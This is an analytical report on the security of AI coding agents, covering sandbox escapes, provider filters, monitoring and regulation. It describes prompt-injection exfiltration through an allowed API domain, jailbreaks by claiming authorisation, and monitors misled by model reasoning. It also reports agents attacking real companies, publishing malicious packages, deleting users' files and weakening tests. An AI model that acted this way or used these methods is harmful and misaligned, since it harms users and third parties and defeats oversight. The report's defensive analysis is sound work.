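The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through the API. Every part of the sandbox worked as designed, including the proxy, which allowed the upload because the destination address was on its list.

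Anthropic now considers each entry on the list "a capability grant", whereas it had previously thought of the entries as places Claude could safely contact. Approving a domain allows everything that its owner lets visitors do there. Anthropic's API, for example, accepts questions for Claude but also stores files for anyone with an account. Similarly, a user who approves GitHub so that her agent can download code also lets the agent upload her code to someone else's project, if it has or finds a suitable key.

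Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes a request to the API only if the request carries the machine's own token. This blocks the route through other people's accounts. Anthropic noted that the proxy it had written itself had failed, while the hypervisor and the other widely used parts of its sandboxes had held up.

The repair works because Anthropic knows exactly what a genuine Cowork request looks like, but most approved sites belong to somebody else. For these, a proxy could filter requests by what they do, for example allowing downloads and refusing uploads. Sandlock can apply such rules, but for encrypted connections the programs in the sandbox have to trust a certificate that lets the proxy read their traffic. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to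 reach sites that aren't on the approved list. Users can substitute a stricter proxy of their own.

Checking only the destination can block uploads that a task requires. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave a small set of tasks to an agent based on one open-weight model. Some tasks included planted instructions to send out a fake secret or change a protected file. A strict sandbox with no network prevented all the harm they looked for, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the first group of tests and 12 of 24 in the second. Every failure was a required upload.

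The researchers then let a program outside the sandbox send any request addressed to the approved service. Legitimate uploads worked again, but the secret could also be stolen again. A filter that searched each upload for the secret let all the legitimate uploads through but missed some altered versions of the secret.

The filter that worked best accepted only the text that the task was supposed to send. At first it rejected text with harmless differences in formatting. After the researchers corrected this, it let through both legitimate uploads and blocked both attacks. The test had only four runs, and the filter needed the right text in advance. This might suit a daily status report, but nobody can specify in advance what an agent should send when it asks for help with a new error.

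Network limits therefore work best when the list of allowed destinations is short and the user knows what each entry allows. SideKernel has a switch that blocks everything except Anthropic's API, which is the shortest possible list for an agent that uses Claude. But that same entry failed in Cowork, and its safety here depends on whether SideKernel's own proxy rejects other people's API keys.

### Files that somebody later runs outside the sandbox

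Code in a sandbox can also affect the host without sending anything over the network, because the agent and the user share the project folder. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a July report from the company Pillar Security, describes boundary failures in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. It lists the failures in the first three as fixed and the two in Antigravity as valid reports that Google rated hard to exploit.

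In most of these cases the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file it had permission to write. A program outside the sandbox later ran the file or treated it as trusted settings. Programmers' tools routinely do this, for example with the start-up hooks in a project's settings, which a colleague usually wrote before there were agents.

Isolating the agent more strongly doesn't solve this. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but if the user's folder is shared between it and the host, a file written on either side is immediately available on the other. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent's blast radius includes everything it can write that the host later trusts.

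Codex provides some protection by making a few sensitive folders inside the project read-only, so a command in the sandbox can't change the settings of version control or of Codex itself. Cohen and colleagues want harnesses to ask the user before an agent creates or changes any file that will start a program automatically. They also want the tools around the agent to run such files under the agent's own limits and to record which files the agent wrote. Their company sells software that monitors for these hand-offs, so it has an interest in the problem, but the makers of three of the products issued fixes, which suggests that they took it seriously too.

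These measures deal with files that run without the user's knowledge, but they don't cover the program she asked for. If the user who lost her documents has an agent write a backup program, the agent can write and test it in a sandbox with a few sample files. She will then run it outside the sandbox, under her own account, because a backup program has to read her documents.

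## What the provider can see and stop from its servers

The backup program will run on the user's laptop under her own account, outside any sandbox and beyond the provider's control. But if the model runs on the provider's servers, her request and the whole program pass through those servers first. The provider can train the model to refuse a request or to ask a question first. It can also filter requests and replies, look for patterns in an account's activity, ban the account, or not release a model.

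How far these measures reach depends on where the code runs:

| Setting | Training | Filters on requests and replies | Account monitoring and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's hosted interpreter | Applies | Cover the request, the code and its results | Cover the whole session |
| Provider's agent on a laptop | Applies | Cover the request, the commands and any output the harness returns | Cover linked sessions, but not effects that produce no output |
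| Third party's agent using the provider's API | Applies, though the harness's maker writes many of the instructions | Cover each request separately | Cover one API key, which many people may share |
| Copy and paste from a chat | Applies | Cover the chat | Cover the chat, but not whether anyone ran the code |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Applies until somebody retrains the model | None | None |

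Some business customers also have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and replies. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't go back later to look for patterns across requests.

### Training the model to refuse or ask

Training affects what a model writes even when it runs on a laptop with no connection to the provider. The user with the full disk would probably still have her documents if the model had asked where she kept them, or had written a script that listed the files before deleting any. A refusal wouldn't have helped her, because she needed the space.

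Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This version attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. Flawed tasks also get into ordinary training by accident. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to check them and found problems in more than 10%.

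Models also respond to signs that they have or lack permission. Anthropic replayed the session in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had mistaken for its fictional target. The model acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding a notice that access wasn't permitted lowered the figure to about 23%, and a firm prohibition in the user's message lowered it to zero. This helps when the user is honest, but a dishonest user can claim to have permission, and the model usually can't check.

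### One injection attempt and a hundred

Providers also train models to ignore instructions planted by outsiders. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection test from the security company Gray Swan, attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted to earlier results.

If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

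1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The measured figure is lower, but rounding alone could explain the difference. A true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1%, and at that rate there is about a 5.4% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed.

Attempts against the same target are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success in a tenth of the test's scenarios, and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only about 6.3% of them, because most of the attempts went into scenarios where nothing works. However, an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one who repeats the same attack.

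The figure for repeated attempts matters most when an attacker can easily try again. Anyone with a company's public Sentry key can send a new fake error report every day. Tenet's fake reports succeeded 85% of the time, far more often than the attacks in Gray Swan's test. The models and harnesses were different, but Tenet's text also looked like the advice the agent was looking for. A low attack success rate on a general test therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate against an attack designed for a particular job.

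### A prompt the user pasted herself

In Anthropic's February exercise, a researcher sent an employee a prompt in an email that looked like ordinary collaboration, asking "can you run this for me?" The employee pasted the prompt into Claude Code, which sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic explains that its defences in the model rely on the user's intent. When a user asks for help with an error and the agent starts uploading passwords because of a line in a README, a filter can look for the mismatch between the request and the action. In the exercise there was no mismatch, because the upload was part of the request. The employee hadn't understood what the prompt asked for, but nothing in the text showed that.

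Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Some contractors might have asked why a set-up task required sending credentials to a stranger's address. A filter could also flag any upload of credentials, whoever requested it, but programmers legitimately send credentials to new servers and services, so the filter would often interrupt their work. Limits on network and file access avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's intent.

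### Filters on requests and replies

Anthropic says its generally released models come with classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited requests, such as requests to write malware. These classifiers work best on text that would be suspicious in any context. The disk-cleaning script contained nothing prohibited, so a filter of this kind would have let it through.

A filter also has to be running to catch anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't check any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they flagged, so nobody could find the missed cases without going back to the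 raw transcripts. These filters weren't for code, but a wrong setting could also disable a code filter without anyone noticing.

### Logs from an intruder's server

In June 2026, OALABS Research published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a case that shows a provider's safeguards from the user's side. An intruder had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and was using it to attack companies. The owner copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the server. It contained working copies of Claude Code and Codex, logs of more than 1,000 sessions, and records of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

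The intruder mostly gave vague orders such as "recon this". Claude looked for weak points, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he usually overcame the agent's reluctance by describing the work as an authorised security test or as research. Across all sessions, Claude produced nine policy violation notices and Codex one. Most appeared when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which is hard to present as part of a test. He reworded his requests and eventually got a list of options, including extortion. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

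The researchers got these logs from the server, but the models ran elsewhere, so the providers had also received the prompts, commands and results. Anthropic had probably received the intruder's full name too, because he asked Claude to edit his CV. The safeguards had the text of the attacks, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they did so little. They mostly treated the intruder's description of the attacks as true.

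The logs can't show whether either company was already investigating the account. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were also at least a generation old, and Anthropic has since added filters that block some hacking requests to its most capable models.

Stricter filters would also hinder people who defend computers. The OALABS researchers ran into several of Claude's policy blocks while using it to build a tool for reading the intruder's logs. One of them argues against adding more refusals, since an honest security tester and a criminal may send the same request. Anthropic's answer is a verification programme for defenders who need help with riskier work. This is more promising than judging the wording of requests, because it lets Anthropic check who somebody is instead of relying on claims in a prompt that the model can't verify.

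Cisco Talos, a security research group, found much the same in prompt logs that attackers had left on various machines. The attackers used no sophisticated tricks and often got a model's help just by claiming to own the target. Some split a harmful project across several sessions so that no single request revealed its purpose. In one case, a model objected to a man building tools to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had given him a working version, which the provider could not take back.

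### Patterns across an account

A provider that reviews activity across a whole account can catch misuse that a filter on single requests would miss. The Claude installation in the OALABS case had belonged to a programmer who used it for months to design websites. The intruder broke into the programmer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied everything on 16 February. A switch from web design to attacks on companies is suspicious even if the user gives an excuse for each request.

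*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80% misused Claude Code, so much of the activity probably took place on machines outside Anthropic's control. Automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find the accounts.

The number of hacking techniques an account used was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. The attackers behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 got the highest risk score, yet they used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. They stood out because they had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction. A provider can detect this only by linking requests, which Anthropic says it can't reliably do when the requests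 come through the API from somebody else's harness.

The share of these accounts that posed a medium or higher risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. The study also covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many Anthropic missed.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

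In July, Anthropic searched its test runs and found the PyPI incident but missed a similar case from January. After finding that case in August, the company ran a much larger search of roughly 481 million transcripts. The sources it lists are its own security tests, other evaluations, training runs and the logs of subagents (agents started by another agent). They don't include customers' sessions.

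An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9% of those scanned. Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. According to The Next Web, almost no other AI company could run a search on this scale.

The same method would probably work less well on customers' sessions. Internet access was a useful warning sign because Anthropic had meant to keep these models offline, but a coding agent on a laptop goes online all the time. Accidental deletions leave even less to search for. The command that deleted the user's documents printed nothing and would look like any other clean-up.

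Anthropic studies customers' sessions in bulk. One analysis covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, using a method designed to protect privacy. Such analysis can show how people use the product, but it isn't a way to find one person's missing folder.

A monitor can misjudge a session even when it has the right transcript. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the session in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

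Auto mode's classifier, which never receives the agent's explanations, would have blocked 66% of the actions in that session, 55% in the session where Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, and only 7% in the one where a research model broke into another company's systems. Anthropic suggests that this last session looked unusually like a normal security exercise. The monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have flagged it, but probably only because the reasoning mentioned the harm. A transcript can leave the harm unclear even in a break-in, and it is unlikely to be clearer when an agent cleans up somebody's disk.

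### Bans and stolen accounts

A ban stops an account from getting more help, but code already on a machine keeps working. The banned person can also open another account or use somebody else's. In the OALABS case, the intruder's folder held archives of several other stolen Claude installations. For a time he and the programmer were using the same installation, so a ban would have cut off the victim too.

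Stolen API keys cause a similar problem. In October 2026 attackers broke into an older system at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent and runs an online platform where some users store their keys. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) reports that programmers then found unauthorised charges on their AI accounts. One of OpenCode's founders said the agent wasn't affected. A provider that received requests with a stolen key would at first have little reason to doubt that they came from its customer. A sudden rise in spending might reveal the theft, but it could also mean that the customer had started a large project.

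### Withholding a model and the limit of open weights

Withholding a model works in all five settings, since nobody can run code from a model they can't use. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release, which also kept it from many people who would have used it to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic expects that it and others will release similarly capable models more widely as defenders strengthen important systems and safeguards improve.

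A provider can withhold only its own models. Since the best open-weight models are probably less than a year behind the best closed ones, withholding a model may delay a danger more than prevent it. Cisco Talos saw one attacker switch from a model that refused a task to an uncensored version, which did it. The OALABS researchers think that less restrictive models, such as Kimi, could do most of what the intruder they studied did.

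For now, attackers seem to use providers' services heavily. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers in the Talos study relied mostly on closed models. But Talos collected its logs from machines running programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which mostly use closed models, so attackers who ran open-weight models with other software would have been less likely to appear.

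### Signatures and provenance records

A provider could also attach a safeguard to the code itself, which would still work after the code left its servers. For example, the provider could use a secret key to compute a digital signature from a file's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that the provider signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A provenance record adds the file's history, such as which model wrote it and which tools built it.

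Both guarantee where code came from, but not what it does. If the provider had signed the disk-cleaning script, the signature would have been valid and the script would still have deleted the documents. Signatures also work better for finished files than for everyday programming, because changing one character of a script invalidates its signature. A command copied from a chat window normally has no signature.

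Signatures would help more against impersonation. In Forever's test, a malicious instruction file made Claude Code send its traffic to a server that posed as the model and returned commands. If the provider signed every reply, the harness could check the signatures and reject commands from such a server, unless the attacker had altered the harness too. Planted instructions would remain a problem. Anthropic points out that checking signatures and pinning versions can catch malicious code but not prompt injection. The planted text isn't a program, and the model's reply to it would carry a genuine signature.

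Provenance records would be most useful after something went wrong. If a provider discovered that one version of its model often wrote a dangerous delete command, people could use the records to find the scripts that version wrote.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification means stating a property of a program's behavior in mathematical terms and proving that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker tests every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The user therefore needs to trust only the checker and the stated property, not the model.

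Formal verification used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs large numbers of unusual inputs to try to make them crash. Such tests can never cover every input, but a proof can. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 of the points where these tests enter the libraries. For a test program *P* and a mathematical model *M* of the computer, the property is roughly:

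for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, *P* run on *x* in *M* exits normally

A normal exit means no crash, no failed internal check and no memory-safety error, in which a program uses memory that it shouldn't. Ruling out memory errors is valuable because attackers often exploit them to take over a program. But the guarantee applies only to those entry points, and *M* represents a Linux system with a RISC-V processor. Most laptops have other kinds of processor, so they run a different compiled version of the library.

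The property also doesn't cover what a program does on purpose. A password stealer that never crashes could satisfy it, and so could the disk-cleaning script. To protect the user's documents, the proof would need a property about deletion:

for every machine state σ, Deleted(*s*, σ) ⊆ Old(*L*, σ)

Here Deleted(*s*, σ) is the set of files that script *s* deletes on a machine in state σ, and Old(*L*, σ) is the set of files in the log folder *L* that are more than thirty days old. The faulty script doesn't have this property, so no valid proof of it exists, and a harness that required one would not have run the script. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one script.

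Someone still has to state the property correctly. If the model wrote both the script and the property, it could set *L* one folder too high in both. The proof would be valid, but the documents would still disappear. The user could prevent this by checking the line that names the folder, which is much easier than checking the whole script.

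## Employers' controls, security guidance and law

Nobody makes home users check the line of code that names the folder it will act on. An employer owns its work laptops, so it can set limits on them that users can't remove. A provider chooses what its own harness allows by default, but only the machine's owner can decide which files, passwords and network connections every program on it can reach.

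### What the owner of a machine can impose

Companies often manage laptops with software that installs settings employees can't change. Anthropic lets administrators use such software to list the folders that employees may share with Claude Cowork. If the list leaves out an employee's personal documents, she can't expose them to the agent by accident. Administrators also decide which add-on tools can run on the host.

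NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* draws on the experience of the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It recommends four levels of permission:

1. The employer blocks access to the most sensitive files, and the user can't override this by approving a request.
2. The agent can read and change files in the project folder without asking, except for configuration files.
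3. The agent can use specific exceptions, such as one key that a tool needs.
4. The harness refuses everything else unless the user approves it, and it asks again each time.

The first level makes up for users who approve almost everything. In Anthropic's February exercise, blocking access to the file that held the cloud credentials would have stopped the theft, whatever the employee clicked.

A company can also send all of a laptop's traffic through a gateway that connects only to approved sites. This kind of egress control covers more than a setting in one harness can, because it applies equally to traffic from a provider's agent, a third party's agent, a pasted command or a downloaded open-weight model. Data can still leave through an approved site, which is the same weakness Anthropic found in Cowork.

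Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. A key stolen at a random moment keeps working for half its lifetime on average, which is six months for a one-year key and half an hour for a one-hour token. NVIDIA suggests a credential broker, a program that issues a short-lived token when a task needs one, so that the agent never holds the permanent key. But malware can use a stolen token within seconds, and an agent under an attacker's influence might ask the broker for another, so the tokens also need narrow permissions.

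An employer can also give agents their own machines. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, recommends running agents in containers, virtual machines or temporary cloud workspaces. If an agent's machine holds one project and no credentials for anything else, the damage it can do is limited to roughly that project. NVIDIA advises rebuilding long-lived virtual machines regularly, for example every week, because keys and code from earlier work build up in them. Employees then have to set up their tools and logins again, which was one of the main complaints in Prasakis's survey of sandbox users.

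### Why Cowork's virtual machine hid activity

Many employers run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records processes, file changes and network connections on each computer and alerts security staff to suspicious activity. This includes activity that the AI company can't see. The chain of processes often shows that an agent started a command, but not whether the employee approved it. EDR is also better at recognising malware than at recognising an agent's mistakes.

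When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Claude ran in a virtual machine, and the isolation that contained it also kept the security software out. The host shows all activity inside the virtual machine as a single process, the hypervisor, so the EDR software doesn't record the individual commands Claude runs there.

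For now, Anthropic lets administrators download event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges isn't the same as live monitoring. Administrators can use the logs to investigate a theft, but not to stop one in progress. The agent's loop and some add-on tools now run on the host, which should make them visible to EDR software, but the code that Claude runs is still inside the virtual machine.

Each arrangement gives the employer a different combination of isolation and visibility:

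| Where the agent's commands run | What they can reach | What the employer can monitor live |
|---|---|---|
| On the laptop, under the employee's account | Everything the employee can reach | Processes, files and connections, mixed with the employee's own |
| On the laptop, under a separate account | What that account may reach | The same, with the agent's activity under its own name |
| In Cowork's virtual machine | Shared folders and approved sites | One process, and traffic that passes through a company gateway |
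| On a separate machine | What the employer puts there | Whatever its monitoring software on that machine records |

A separate machine can provide both isolation and visibility, but somebody has to pay for and maintain it. For a virtual machine on a laptop, monitoring its outgoing traffic is probably the best substitute for seeing inside it.

Such monitoring helped the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test. AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic, by contrast, took six days to discover its model's malicious package on PyPI. However, traffic monitoring can detect a problem only once data is moving, and it cannot detect an agent deleting files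 on the laptop.

### OWASP and NVIDIA on coding agents

OWASP's advice is mainly for programmers and the people who run their projects. It tells them to be suspicious of packages less than 30 days old and to review every file an agent has changed, since agents often edit files they weren't asked to change. It also tells reviewers to look for tests that an agent has deleted or weakened to make a failing program appear to pass. OWASP warns that telling version control to ignore a file doesn't stop an agent from reading it.

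NVIDIA relies less on people's judgement. It calls three controls mandatory: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, changes to files outside the project folder, and changes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. It wants the operating system, rather than the harness, to enforce such limits.

OWASP would let an agent change its own instruction files if a programmer explicitly approves, but NVIDIA would forbid this even with approval and have the user edit such configuration files by hand. NVIDIA's rule seems better because people approve requests so readily. It would also have blocked the changes in Forever's tests, where a planted file led agents to alter their own settings.

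Neither guide does much to address unintentional errors inside the permitted folder. NVIDIA's guide excludes the risks of inaccurate or manipulated output, treating them as "user-level responsibilities". OWASP recommends a human owner for every change and holds the programmer who commits the code responsible for it.

### Government guidance in 2026

The most detailed government advice for employers is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and a co-author, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Read literally, this rules out running a coding agent on an engineer's laptop that holds the keys to the company's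 servers.

The agencies give separate advice to companies that build agents and to those that sell or operate them. Builders should give each agent its own cryptographic identity and provide points where a human can interrupt it. Operators should require human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records, and shouldn't let the agent decide which actions need approval. In one of the agencies' examples, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

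The agencies also want to prevent agents from writing to their own logs. Claude Code's session record is a plain text file on the laptop, so an unsandboxed agent with the user's permissions could change it. ASD's ACSC and its partners also acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that agents' logs can be too large and repetitive to yield much useful information.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC tells organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or harness. They should also block network access by default where possible, use short-lived credentials and be able to halt an agent immediately. DIGIT reports that the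 advice is mainly for organisations that build the environments agents run in. It is a stopgap until the NCSC finishes its formal guidance.

The NCSC believes AI-generated code currently presents "intolerable risks" for many organisations, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*.

In the United States, recent work has focused on the providers' own tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though some may also apply to companies that deploy them. The practices include notifying affected parties and the government after an incident. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the October guidance as the government's most detailed advice on securing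 sandboxes for model tests.

Guidance for ordinary users of agents is further behind. NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting its widely used catalogue of security controls to AI. Digital Health Insights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025) reports that the version for single agents should cover coding assistants. NIST planned to publish its first public draft in early fiscal 2026, a year that began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents only as a proposed use case, and the one draft available was an outline for predictive AI. (An executive order of September 2026 requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

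| Guidance | Users | Employers | Vendors and providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Check packages, review every changed file and take responsibility for it | Approve packages and tools; flag changes to build files and tests | Little |
| NVIDIA | Approve each exception separately; judge the output | Set blocks that users can't override; limit network access and secrets | Sandbox every part of the tool; clear out old sandboxes |
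| ASD's ACSC and partners | Little | Start with low-risk tasks; log activity; name who is accountable | Give agents identities, safe defaults and logs |
| NCSC, August 2026 | Little | Block network access by default; be able to halt agents | The same, if they build the environment |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | None | Some practices may apply | Limit access during tests; report incidents |

None of this guidance is much help to the woman with the full disk, because she manages and secures her own laptop and probably doesn't know what an allowlist is.

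### Signs of adoption

Nobody seems to have counted how many employers follow this advice. OWASP says many programmers run agents with automatic approval and the programmers' own full permissions, but gives no figure. The closest thing to a count is Prasakis's small survey, in which a minority of users had a separate sandbox.

In the study of unregistered names in llms.txt files, the researchers' test packages contacted their server from machines inside some large companies. A gateway that allowed only approved sites would almost certainly have blocked these connections, so some large companies had no such control on at least some machines in the summer of 2026, months after the joint guidance appeared. The study can't show how common this was, because blocked connections would not have reached the server.

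### Reading code before running it

Programmers have long told beginners to read code before running it. This is still good advice for a one-line command from a chat, if the user can understand it, but it is much harder to follow when an agent writes the code. If an agent writes 3,000 lines in an afternoon and a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour, reading it all would take ten hours, not counting the packages the agent installed or the commands it ran.

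The way people use agents also makes the rule harder to apply. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, defined by what the agent may do and what the human still approves. At the lower levels, the user approves suggestions or sets of changes, so she can read the code before accepting it. At level 3, the agent runs commands on her machine and she approves individual commands. At level 4, she reviews only the finished result, after the agent has run the code many times to test it. The same product can operate at different levels, and Anthropic moved many users closer to level 4 when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

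Even a patient reader of a project's files would miss a harmful command that isn't in them, as in 0DIN's demonstration. Programmers may also be too confident in their code. Jha and colleagues cite research in which programmers who used AI assistants wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

A narrower review rule would be easier to follow. OWASP asks for extra scrutiny of files that run automatically during installation, building, testing or deployment, and of any change that adds a network connection or a download. A programmer can realistically read those every time. For a script that deletes files, the programmer can read the line that names the folder. People who can't read code need a harness that shows the consequences in plain language or can undo them.

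### State laws on large providers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the most capable models. These laws place duties on large providers, not on employers, users or the makers of small harnesses. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires providers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. It also requires reports of "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days.

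Deleted documents don't qualify as such an incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a provider loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its provider to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

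Under the law, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An incident that caused $5,000 in damage per laptop would have to affect more than 200,000 laptops to meet the damage threshold. It would also have to involve a kind of conduct the law lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, reports that providers will have 72 hours to report an incident and that fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting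 in 2028. These laws may help users indirectly by leading providers to test their models more carefully, but none seems likely to require a provider to report one person's lost files.

The voluntary federal practices from NIST, NSA and CISA define an incident more broadly, as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and breaking its operator's explicit or implicit limits. An incident can happen during ordinary use and doesn't have to injure anyone. An agent that wiped a home directory while cleaning up a project would probably qualify. But the agencies count actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, so an agent that obeyed a planted AGENTS.md file wouldn't qualify on that basis. A pasted script wouldn't qualify either, because no agent ran it.

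### California's suit against OpenAI

A court may address individual harm more fully than these laws do. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A ruling on that question could help settle what a provider should expect its agents to do.

The ruling might not easily extend to agents running on a user's laptop, because OpenAI ran the agents in that case itself, in its own test. When an agent deletes a user's files, the provider can argue that the user approved the command, switched off the sandbox or chose another company's harness. A court would then have to decide whether the provider should have foreseen that too. The published figures on how often users approve commands could make it harder for a provider to deny that it should have.

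### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and Product Liability Directive

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements sold in the EU, which should include a commercial coding agent that people download. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security.

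The act's definition of a severe incident includes one that could lead to malicious code running on a user's systems, so the act, unlike the state laws, can cover an attack on an ordinary laptop. It applies less clearly to planted instructions. If an agent obeyed a malicious AGENTS.md file, its manufacturer could argue, as Forever Security did, that the product had worked as designed. An accident, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, may not be a security incident.

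The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they weren't negligent. EU countries must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for the destruction or corruption of data, but not if they used the data for professional purposes. A user could therefore claim for lost family documents, but a programmer whose agent deleted a client's project couldn't. This excludes many of the likely losses, because so much of the work people give to coding agents is professional.

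She would still have to show that the product was defective, although a court can presume this when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain. The court can also reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, for example by approving a command she should have refused. Her claim would be harder still if she had copied and pasted the code from a chatbot. The directive's recitals say that "mere source code" isn't a product, so she would probably have to argue that the chatbot was defective, not the script.

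Both laws exempt free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small harness therefore has no duties to its users under either law, but a company that builds the same code into a product it sells takes on the manufacturer's duties. The Cyber Resilience Act also places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use. It is harder to tell whether the exemption covers an open-source harness whose maker also sells an online service, and the answer depends largely on how closely the two are connected.

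| Rule | An agent deletes documents by mistake | An agent follows a planted instruction | A user pastes a faulty script |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, unless people are hurt or losses are catastrophic | The same | The same |
| US federal practices (voluntary) | Probably, if the action is significant | Not as the main cause | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Doubtful | Possibly, if malicious code could run | Unlikely |
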